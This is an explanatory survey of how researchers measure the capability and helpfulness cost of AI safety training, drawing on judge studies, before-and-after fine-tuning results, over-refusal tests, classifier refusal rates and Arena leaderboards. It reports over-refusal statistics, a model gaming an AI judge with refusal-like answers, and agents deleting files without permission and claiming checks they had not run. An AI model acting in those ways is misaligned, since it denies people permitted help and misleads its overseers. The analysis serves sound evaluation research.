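*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares the preferences of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with human votes on 27,734 pairs of responses. A program looked for recurring differences between the paired responses, with no refusals labeled in advance. Another model described each difference in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning.

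One of these differences concerned inappropriate or harmful requests. Fulfilling such a request, rather than refusing it, helped a response about 6 percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. For requests that were only potentially sensitive, Claude favoured compliance about 4 points less than people did, while the other two judges were close to the human figure.

The gap therefore persists, at least for some judges and some requests. It isn't comparable to the 21-point gap between GPT-4o and people in Pasch's regression, though it looks much smaller. A difference discovered by a program is a less precise label than "this response is a refusal", and imprecise labels make any effect look smaller. Running the newer judges on the battles Pasch has already classified could give a comparable figure.

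An AI judge's preference for refusals can also look like favouritism. GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Its disagreement with people over harmful requests was present in about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and they didn't. Wedgwood and colleagues think this explains part of the apparent bias.

They also report that GPT-5.1 preferred more cautious legal advice than Reddit users did, rejecting suggestions such as lawsuits and surveillance equipment. That result needs checking because the model and the users agreed on only about 30% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Swapped labels in the data could explain the low agreement, and correcting them would reverse the finding.

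### What the judge is told

An AI judge's verdict on a refusal depends on its instructions. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reproduces Arena-Hard's instructions, which have the judge assess whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. They define a helpful answer as one that "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions". The criteria also cover creativity, errors and missing information, but not safety.

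Suppose a user asks two models for a fake message from a bank. One writes it and the other declines. Under Arena-Hard's definition of helpfulness, the first model should win. If the judge's instructions were changed to require models to decline to help with fraud, the second should win, even though the responses are the same.

Having the judge write its own answer complicates this. If the judge declines to write the message, it compares both responses with its own refusal, and the response that refuses may win despite the instructions. The verdict then depends on the judge's safety training.

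Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how much instructions matter, using pairs of responses with known correct verdicts. They gave small Qwen 3 models a rubric that defined a correct refusal and penalised refusing safe requests. On safety questions, the rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%. Letting the model reason before its verdict helped less, raising accuracy to 87.7%. The rubric didn't help the smallest model, which already scored slightly below chance.

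Changing an AI judge's instructions can change many of its verdicts but barely move the overall score. Yorke had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts under eight sets of instructions. Telling it to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts but moved the overall score by half a point. Much of the change in outcomes was noise, since rerunning the default instructions changed 21.2% of outcomes.

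Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning had a larger effect, lowering the score from 53.5 to 49.4, mainly because the judge called many more ties. Read as win rates, those scores are 28 Arena points apart, which is more than the entire rating loss from safety training in many of the examples so far. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same judge and the same instructions for both versions, and several runs of each.

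Models can still exploit a fixed judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a small model trained against an AI judge won about 90% of Arena-Hard's creative-writing comparisons with responses that resembled refusals.

### Judges' preferences and measured ability

AI judges may be unreliable about refusals, and in a 2025 ICLR conference paper, Feuer and colleagues doubt that they can detect a capability cost either. They built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) from 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. Its 152,380 items all have known correct answers, so no judge's preferences affect the score.

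They used it on small Llama 3 models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Starting model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Every model lost knowledge while its Arena-Hard score rose. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Of the six versions, the one with the highest Arena-Hard score came fifth in knowledge, fifth in instruction following and third in safety.

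In a separate experiment, the team altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the Arena-Hard score by 13%. Shortening the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. With a judge like this, the score might hardly drop if safety training made a model somewhat less accurate but left its style alone. It could drop sharply if the training made the answers terse, even if the model lost no knowledge.

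Other parts of the paper are weaker. When the team asked four judges to score style, correctness, safety and other qualities separately, the style scores matched the overall verdicts almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. But each judge gave both the separate scores and the overall verdict, and a judge that has already picked a winner may repeat that choice in its style score. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so safety had little chance to influence the result.

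The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.40 between Arena-Hard and HELM, a collection of tests with known answers, compared with 0.81 between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. Because these figures come from only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.4 to nearly 0.9. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the finding that the three Llama models lost knowledge while their judged scores rose.

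## Testing the same model before and after safety training

The most direct way to measure how much capability a model loses through safety training is to test it before and after on questions with known answers, so that personal taste doesn't affect the score. *SAVeR² (2026)* calls any drop in the score a "safety tax".

Researchers who tested the same model before and after safety training found results ranging from no loss to a loss of almost half the model's mathematical ability. Much of the difference comes from how they did the training.

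### A large loss in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) safety-trained one such model, s1.1-32B, separately on two sets of 1,000 examples. In the first, DirectRefusal, each harmful question comes with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal. In the second, SafeChain, the reasoning is long and written for the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests and how often the model gave a harmful answer to a harmful question.

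| Version | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model that s1.1 was built from | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1 before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points. On AIME, the model solved 9 problems after SafeChain instead of 12, which is weak evidence by itself because the test has only 30 problems. On MATH-500, it solved 21 fewer problems after SafeChain and 214 fewer after DirectRefusal.

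After safety training with DirectRefusal, s1.1 failed 47% of the MATH-500 problems it used to solve. Even this larger loss would lower a model's arena score by only 5 or 6 points, because few arena prompts are mathematical and voters sometimes miss mistakes.

Huang and colleagues trained the model only on safety examples, for five passes, so nothing in the training rewarded it for keeping its mathematical skill. They describe this as a simplified version of what developers do. DeepSeek, whose procedure they based theirs on, says it refined its model's reasoning during the same stage that made the model more harmless. The experiment shows how much damage careless safety training can do, but it is a poor guide to how much ability a released model has lost.

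The loss also varied between models. After training on SafeChain, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point on GPQA, or two questions, though its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that SafeChain harmed the DeepSeek model less because a related DeepSeek model had written the training examples.

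DirectRefusal's short reasoning may not explain its larger loss, although the model could have learned from it to think less about everything. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models (2026)* cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy. The paper also describes a method that protects reasoning during safety training by freezing the parameters that matter most for it.

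### Circuit breakers

In robustness fine-tuning, an early method seemed to cost almost nothing. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their internal activity goes off course when they begin to produce harmful text, which stops them from completing it. A separate set of ordinary conversations taught the models to behave as before on everything else. The team tested two open models:

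| Measure | Llama 3 8B before | After | Mistral 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on six knowledge and reasoning tests | 68.8 | 68.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| MT-Bench (AI judge, out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Refusals on WildChat prompts | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmful requests answered, average over attacks | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The models lost very little ability, as measured by both the tests with known answers and the AI judge. But Llama's refusals nearly tripled on the WildChat prompts, which the team used to check for over-refusal. If voters penalized these refusals as they did in Pasch's data, the 4 additional refusals per 100 prompts would lower Llama's Arena score by about 10 points, even though the model lost hardly any skill.

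The paper contrasts its result with an older adversarially trained Mistral that scored 6.00 on MT-Bench. That model was trained differently from the model that scored 7.60, so the 1.6-point gap doesn't measure the same model before and after safety training.

Even the tiny MT-Bench changes are less certain than they look. *AnchorRep (2026)* tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama released by Zou and colleagues, and it scored 0.76 points higher than the original model. When the researchers repeated the training using the official recipe, their version scored 0.18 points lower than the original. They did not find out why the two results differed. They also used the original Llama as the judge, and a small model may be unreliable at grading its own answers. Still, three measurements of one method on one model gave changes of −0.05, +0.76 and −0.18, so any single figure is hard to trust.

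### Accuracy, judged quality and refusals side by side

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared five kinds of robustness fine-tuning, including their own, on five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on six multiple-choice tests and had an AI judge score the models' answers to MT-Bench. They also counted how often each model answered harmless prompts: 50 from XSTest, a set of prompts that only look dangerous, and 1,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows some of the results.

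| Model and training | Accuracy | MT-Bench | XSTest answered | Alpaca answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 61.2 | 6.4 | 98% | 98.9% |
| with CAT | 62.1 | 5.3 | 18% | 85.0% |
| with fail-closed training | 61.0 | 6.1 | 92% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 67.5 | 6.8 | 100% | 97.4% |
| with augmented refusal training | 51.4 | 6.8 | 100% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 68.4 | 7.0 | 94% | 98.7% |
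| with augmented refusal training | 64.2 | 4.8 | 98% | 95.8% |
| with fail-closed training | 68.0 | 7.1 | 96% | 98.4% |

CAT is an older method that trains a model against small disturbances to the numbers representing its input. It raised Llama's accuracy slightly, but it also increased the share of ordinary instructions the model declined from 1% to 15%. At Pasch's rate, that increase would lower the model's Arena score by about 33 points. Accuracy tests of this kind usually miss refusals because researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so the model cannot decline.

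Changes in accuracy often didn't match changes in judged quality. In 14 of the 25 combinations of model and method, accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell by less than 1 point, but the MT-Bench score for those 14 dropped by an average of 0.6 points out of 10. Some of that drop could come from refusals, and some could come from worse writing, which multiple-choice tests don't measure.

The Gemma 2 9B result seems to show the opposite disagreement, with accuracy down by 16 points and MT-Bench unchanged. The result needs checking because the trained model's MT-Bench score and both of its answering rates match the original's to the last digit. Either the training hardly changed the model's behaviour or some figures in the row are wrong.

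Fail-closed training, Coalson and Hong's own method, is the best example here of safety training with little loss. It finds the pattern of internal activity that a model relies on to refuse, disables it, and retrains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this several times so that no single failure can stop the model from refusing. On Qwen, the method cut the success rate of attacks from 28.5% to 1.1%, while all four scores in the table stayed within 2 points of the original. The loss was larger on some other models. The share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 72% to 46% on Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 76% on Gemma 2 9B.

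The researchers also varied how much weight the training gave to preserving ordinary behaviour. With no weight, a small Gemma model answered 41% of harmless prompts, averaged across two sets. With the highest weight, it answered 94.5%, and the success rate of attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Accuracy went from 60.0% to 60.5%, so a developer could not have told the two models apart by accuracy alone.

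Another test by Coalson and Hong supports the suspicion about DeepSeek and SafeChain. They normally trained each model on answers it had written itself. When they used ready-made answers from elsewhere, the trained model was easier to attack and answered fewer harmless prompts. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) also used a model's own responses as training examples. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt the same way whether or not someone had added a misleading cue, such as the user's own opinion. They argue that using the model's own responses avoids the loss of ability that outdated examples can cause.

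### Unchanged benchmarks and a lower win rate

All these models are small or old by current standards. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on a more recent commercial model, GPT-5-Mini. The team trained it to follow the more trusted source when instructions conflict. For example, an app's developer outranks the app's user, and both outrank text in a web page. The training tasks were simple enough for a short program to check the answers, and the team mixed in some ordinary work, such as writing, to keep the model from losing ability.

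| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 83% | 83% |
| AIME 2024 | 93% | 94% |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The benchmarks show no loss after safety training, but both preference measures fell. The model's win rate against o1 dropped from 71% to 66%. Under the Arena formula, that reduces its lead from 156 points to 115, a drop of about 40 points. Because the published win rates are rounded, the true drop could be anywhere from about 32 to 49 points. Guo and colleagues describe the declines in both measures as slight regressions, but a 40-point drop would look considerable on a public leaderboard.

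Refusals probably explain little of the drop in win rate. At Pasch's rate, the trained model would have had to refuse 14 more prompts per hundred to lose 5 percentage points. The chat prompts were meant to represent ordinary, economically valuable uses of ChatGPT. The model also did about as well on an outside test of over-refusal after training (90%) as before (91%), but that test covers passwords and similar secrets, so the model could still be refusing more often elsewhere.

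The answers may have become stiffer or plainer. The preference score, which measures style, fell along with the win rate. If style alone caused the drop, the model is as capable as before and people just like its manner less. But it may also have become worse at drafting a report or planning a project, which no test with an answer key would have detected. Experts could check for such a loss by grading both versions' work for content without knowing which version wrote it.

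The benchmarks could also have missed a loss in mathematics and science. The original model already solved about 28 of the 30 AIME problems. When most questions are easy for a model, it can become somewhat weaker and still get them right. Researchers call such a test saturated. A harder test, on which the original model scored around 50%, would be more sensitive.

The experiment also has no control group, such as a second copy of GPT-5-Mini given the same amount of training on simple tasks without conflicting instructions. Any extra training on narrow tasks might make a chatbot's answers less appealing, whether or not the tasks concern safety. If the second copy also lost 40 points, the safety content would not be the cause of the drop.

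### How over-refusal tests choose their prompts

An over-refusal test gives a model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a process on a Linux computer. XSTest (2023) has 250 such prompts, written by hand, and 200 harmful ones, without which a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench (2024) used language models to produce many more of these harmless prompts.

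*Safety for Whom? (2026)* shows how researchers now generate harmless prompts that look dangerous, in this case for training. It lists 18 reasons why such a prompt might look dangerous, including double meanings, figures of speech, fiction, satire and questions about history. A language model writes short prompts of each type. A moderation model then removes any it classifies as harmful, and another filter removes those for which the researchers could not get a proper answer from the model they were training.

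That last filter makes sense for training, which needs an answer to learn from, but in a test it would remove exactly the prompts the model refuses. The moderation filter will also make a test too easy if the moderation model is overcautious, because it will throw out the harmless prompts that look most dangerous.

Newer tests cover areas that older ones cover only lightly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses XSTest alongside FalseReject and Fortress, whose harmless prompts deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take spoken input.

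Researchers often train on the tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues included XSTest in the ordinary conversations on which circuit-breaker training was supposed to preserve the model's behavior. Coalson and Hong trained on 200 of XSTest's harmless prompts and tested on the other 50. A model trained this way could learn to answer prompts in the style of XSTest and still refuse a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

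Training a model on samples from a test doesn't guarantee a good score on that test. *Addition by Subtraction (2026)* found that the DeepRefusal method made Llama 3 8B refuse close to half of the harmless XSTest prompts, although its training had included samples from both XSTest and OR-Bench. Coalson and Hong measured 30% for the same method and model, but they used only 50 prompts. Their figure therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which accounts for much of the difference.

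A model's refusal rate on artificial prompts is little guide to ordinary use. XSTest shows which kinds of prompts a model refuses, but only real prompts can show how often users send them. Llama 3 8B with CAT refused 82% of the XSTest prompts. If 1% of an arena's prompts were like these, refusing them at that rate would lose the model about 2 points, far less than the 33 points from its refusals of ordinary instructions.

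### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Researchers also have to decide how to score refusals on tests of ability. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the questions and gets 80% of the rest right. If refusals count as errors, its score is 72%, and the refusals look like lost knowledge. If researchers leave refusals out, its score is 80%. That score could even rise after safety training if the model refuses mostly the hard questions.

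How a study counts refusals affects its results for current models. *BioFirewall (2026)* asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% and 37.6%, respectively, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Counting refusals as warnings instead of excluding them changed the share of toxins detected by a factor of about ten.

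Neither scoring method measures the model's knowledge. Refusals are related to the hazard, so excluding them discards information, but a refusal to examine a sequence doesn't prove that the model identified it. A before-and-after study should report the refusal rate and the accuracy under both scoring methods, preferably for each subject. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a model has lost knowledge of biology or is refusing to answer questions about it.

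### Refusals on real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates on real users' queries for its Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers, like the ones it later added to Claude Fable 5, are separate from the model, so they can't reduce its skill. But they can block harmless requests, and running them takes computing power.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The company says this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)*, says the researchers estimated such increases from the amount of text each classifier would process, based on the average length of 1,000 real exchanges.

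Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper system. A very simple classifier reads Claude's internal activity during every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier for a closer look. The team ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025 as a "shadow" deployment, in which a system normally records its decisions without enforcing them. The paper compares four systems:

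| System | Live queries refused | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the paper's own comparison, they fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.38% figure was also an increase that could have been due to chance. The drop in computing overhead is much clearer. Cutting the original 23.7% overhead to 3.5% of its size leaves about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's statement that the new system adds roughly 1%.

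The company's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate for harmless queries should be lower. Even if every refusal were a mistake, only one query in 2,000 would be affected, which would lower an Arena score by about 0.1 points.

An average refusal rate across all traffic also doesn't show how much refusals vary between professions, and it can change when a company covers more subjects or makes its classifiers stricter.

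### Rewarding safety and helpfulness together

Real traffic also contains users' reactions, which developers can use for training, but users often object to correct refusals. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores, on 186,000 reactions from WildChat. An AI model looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected the labels on about 572 of them.

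With 0.3% of the labels corrected, the reward model preferred a correct refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without the corrections. On harmless prompts, however, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%, so the corrections also introduced a smaller bias against helpful answers.

A developer can reduce over-refusal by rewarding both safe and helpful behaviour. Guo and colleagues included tasks that look forbidden but are allowed, such as repeating a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and gave no reward for refusing them. Without these tasks, GPT-5-Mini's safety score was slightly higher (97.4% rather than 95.7%), but its helpfulness on sensitive conversations was much lower (61.3% rather than 77.3%). Most of the over-refusal was therefore avoidable, with a small loss of safety.

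The wording of the training examples matters too. *Refuse without Refusal (2026)* found that stock statements such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" teach a model to react to superficial features of a prompt. Models trained only on the reasons for refusing still declined harmful requests but refused fewer harmless ones.

Kim and Kumar train their model, SEAR, with rewards that compete within a single response. They noticed that reasoning models seldom explore a harmful interpretation of a prompt, and that when they do, they often go on to give a harmful answer. SEAR earns one reward for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earns a reward for being helpful. Working out what a harmful request would involve is meant to help the model recognise harmless prompts.

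When the rewards were added together and the total was applied to the whole response, the model soon learned to give safe answers. Training then kept making its reasoning more harmful, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar solved this by applying each reward only to the part of the response it concerned. They also capped the reward for harmful reasoning, so the model earned nothing extra for reasoning that was more harmful than necessary.

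Each model's score combines the share of attacks it resisted with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered. SEAR scored 0.930 out of 1. A model trained on the same data with a reward only for the final answer scored 0.892, and one trained with the summed rewards scored 0.910. SEAR also beat a model several times its size, which scored 0.909.

The combined score is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares), which slightly favours models with uneven rates. A model that resisted every attack and answered 80% of the harmless prompts would score 0.906, while one that managed 90% on both would score 0.900. A model that refused everything would still score 0.707. The two separate rates are therefore more informative than the combined score.

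SEAR has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on a large commercial model. A developer would also have to decide whether users should see reasoning that deliberately explores how to do harm. Kim and Kumar report that SEAR did better on general tests of mathematics, science and reading than the models trained with the other two kinds of reward. They don't compare its scores with those of the model they started from, so they haven't measured whether the training made it less capable.

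## Preference tests designed to isolate the cost

Tests with answer keys miss the loss of some skills, such as drafting a report, so researchers still need preferences to measure those losses. But they can choose the prompts more carefully than in an arena and record more than a vote.

### Sorting the prompts first

The simplest change is to sort the prompts into legitimate, borderline and harmful ones and publish a win rate for each group. In the invented example, the careful model that lost 14.5 Arena points overall would trail by about 6 points on legitimate prompts and about 240 on harmful ones. Readers could then see that most of the loss came from refusals the developer wanted.

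People should sort the prompts before seeing any answers, because a refusal can make an innocent prompt look suspicious. Several people should label each prompt, and the prompts they disagree about belong in the borderline group. The question about recovering deleted messages from a phone may be one of these. Win rates on borderline prompts are hard to interpret, so reporting how often each model answered them is more useful.

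Ordinary traffic contains few harmful prompts. If 3% of 8,000 battles involve them, that is only 240 battles, with a margin of error of about 37 points either way. A researcher would need to collect extra harmful prompts and correct for the surplus when calculating an overall figure.

Matched prompts make the comparison more precise. Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark* describes a test of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The test pairs each harmful task with a benign one on the same subject. If safety training lowers a model's results on the benign tasks, the subject alone can't justify the drop.

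Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also covers both sides, measuring how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own. Measuring the drawbacks of safety training would require separate scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

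### Matching the prompts to the use

Once each group has its own win rate, a company can average them in the proportions it expects from its own users.

Reweighting takes little effort, but it makes the result less precise. Suppose medical prompts make up 5% of an arena's battles but half of the prompts from a company's users. Each medical battle then has to count 19 times as much as each non-medical one, and the reweighted result from 10,000 battles is about as precise as an unweighted result from 1,900.

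Reweighting also assumes that the arena's medical prompts resemble the company's. They may differ, since health workers ask more about surgery and other people ask more about sleep. Giving the arena's medical prompts more weight does not change their topics.

Jung and colleagues propose letting readers set the weights. In their interface, a reader picks groups of prompts from the 2025 arena votes, decides how much each group should count, and sees how the ranking changes. Ten practitioners tried it in a study, and the researchers take the results as a sign that such a tool helps people choose a model for their own needs. The study was not designed to test whether they chose better models.

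Narrow topics fit a reader's needs more closely, but each has fewer battles and wider margins of error. Jung and colleagues settled on 400 topics as a compromise. They divided the categories into those whose rankings differ a lot and those whose rankings hardly differ, and 86% of prompts stayed in the same group when they repeated the sorting with different settings. The categories are therefore fairly stable, but a reader's weights depend on a sorting that could have come out somewhat differently.

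Topic labels alone don't isolate the drawbacks of safety training. Giving more weight to computer security gives more weight to requests from intruders as well as from engineers testing their own networks. The tool would need a second label for whether a model should answer each request.

With that label, readers could also decide how much an intended refusal should count. In the invented example, someone who gives harmful prompts no weight would put the loss at about 6 points, and someone who counts every vote would put it at 14.5. They have the same results but disagree about what matters, and publishing a single score makes that choice for them without telling them. A developer could also pick its weights after seeing the results, so it should either publish them beforehand or show the result for a range of weights.

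### Counting only battles in which both models answer

A researcher interested only in lost skill could exclude every battle that contains a refusal. That removes the refusal penalty but hides any skill lost on the prompts the model refuses, as does adding a column for refusals to the regression.

In an invented example, one prompt in ten is about chemistry, and safety training has damaged two models equally. When either model answers a chemistry prompt, it wins 30% of its battles against the original model, and it wins half of its battles on other prompts. One model answers every prompt, and the other refuses eight out of ten chemistry prompts.

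| Damaged model | Battles counted, per 100 prompts | Win rate | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 48.0% | 14 points |
| Refuses most chemistry | 92 | 49.6% | 3 points |

The two models have the same skills, but the one that refuses more appears to have lost much less skill. A developer who relied on this measure could improve the model's results by making it refuse tasks it had become bad at.

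The problem is worse on a public ranking, where models are compared with different opponents. Each pair of models leaves out a different set of prompts, so the scores would no longer be based on the same prompts.

A researcher comparing two versions of one model can give both the same prompts and list which ones each refused. The comparison is sound for the prompts that both answered. For the rest, the researcher can bound the result by assuming first that the safety-trained version would have lost on every prompt it refused, and then that it would have won on all of them. If it refuses 2% of legitimate prompts and wins half of the others, its true win rate is between 49% and 51%, or within 7 Elo points of even. If it refuses 10%, the range widens to between 45% and 55%, or 35 Elo points either way, which is too wide to be of much use.

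Test designers also have to decide what counts as an answer. A filter that detects refusals by searching for "I cannot" will miss a response that talks around the question without helping. The comparison will stay in the data, and if the model loses the vote, it will appear to have lost skill.

### Rating harm and accuracy beside the vote

Clinicians scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy as well as voting on them, and Elhassan and colleagues used these scores to correct the ranking by votes. If a clinician preferred one answer but had scored the other higher on either quality, the researchers reversed her vote. They then refitted the Bradley-Terry model.

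Only 4% of votes had gone to the answer scored as more harmful and 2.1% to the one scored as less accurate, so the rule reversed between 4% and 6% of these votes. That can still matter, because each reversal turns a win into a loss. If 5% of a model's battles changed from wins to losses, and none changed in its favour, its score would fall by about 35 points. Elhassan and colleagues report that several conservative models rose in the ranking and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones fell. They add that the models had faced different tasks, so the new order partly reflects which models got the hard cases.

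The correction treats the scores as right whenever they conflict with the vote. A one-point difference on a five-point scale outweighs everything else, so an answer that is slightly less accurate but far more complete loses. But clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, so the correction sometimes replaces a considered choice with a rather unreliable score.

The rule also fails when one answer scores higher on safety and the other on accuracy. The researchers then reverse the clinician's vote whichever answer she picks, because the one she rejected scored higher on one of the two measures. Such cases can't be common, since so few votes conflict with the scores at all, but they show that a higher score on either measure alone shouldn't be enough to reverse a vote.

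Refusals are a more serious problem for measuring the cost this way. A refusal contains nothing false and may contain nothing dangerous, so if raters score it as harmless, it can take the vote from a useful answer with a small flaw. A model that refuses too much will then rise in the rankings. It is safer to leave the votes unchanged and report the ratings beside them.

Arena has tried something similar since July 2026, using software to check the facts. It takes a random sample of battles, extracts each claim that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that the claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins on factuality, by a margin that depends on the gap. Arena then fits one set of scores to both the votes and the factuality results, with factuality counting for 25%. By launch it had labelled over 2 million claims, and 87% of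 those in ordinary text battles were labelled true.

Its rules for a model that makes no claims are unusually kind to caution:

| Claims in the two responses | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both make claims | The more accurate response wins |
| Only one does, and its claims are mostly true | Tie |
| Only one does, and its claims are mostly false | The response without claims wins |
| Neither does | The battle doesn't count towards factuality |

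This corrects for one of the clearest faults of votes, people's preference for an invented answer over an admission of ignorance. But the rules treat an unjustified refusal the same way as an admission of ignorance. If the other response is accurate, a refusal that would lose 0.35 of a win on votes alone loses about 0.26 on the combined score, even if the model should have answered. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that full weight on factuality would reward models for claiming nothing. Readers can't yet change the 25% weight on factuality, although the method would allow it.

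Arena found that as the weight on factuality rose, the scores of Anthropic's Claude models fell or stayed flat, while those of OpenAI's GPT models rose or stayed flat. These results don't suggest that votes had hidden a general advantage for careful companies. Some of the fall in Claude scores is expected, because adding a measure that is only weakly related to votes, as factuality is, tends to pull down whichever models lead on votes.

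### Arena's separate safety rankings

Arena introduced its alignment leaderboard, the Alignment Index, on 8 October 2026. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not run. The menu on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) now lists alignment as a separate ranking, beside coding, work and chat.

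An agent safety ranking followed on 3 December. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models worked in a sandbox with no internet connection, and other models graded whether they had helped with the requests.

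On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Requests for scams succeeded more often (18.9%) than requests for cyberattacks (11.6%). When a model first used a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing.

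On average, models fulfilled 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. These were separate runs with nobody pressing the model, so they don't show that models become more likely to comply if someone keeps asking, as the news report concludes. If every run had an independent 15% chance of compliance, models would fulfil 56% of requests at least once in five runs. The much lower observed figure suggests that models tend to refuse some requests every time and fulfil others repeatedly.

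Neither ranking shows how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness. The agent safety ranking contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would come first with a compliance rate of zero. The Alignment Index uses real work, but like the agent safety ranking, it compares finished models from different companies, which differ in far more than their safety training.

The agent safety ranking can measure part of the benefit of safety training. If a developer ran the same 735 requests on two versions of one model, it could compare the number of harmful tasks the careful version declined with the number of votes it lost. Arena describes the ranking as a preview and plans to test closed models next.

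### Following what users do next

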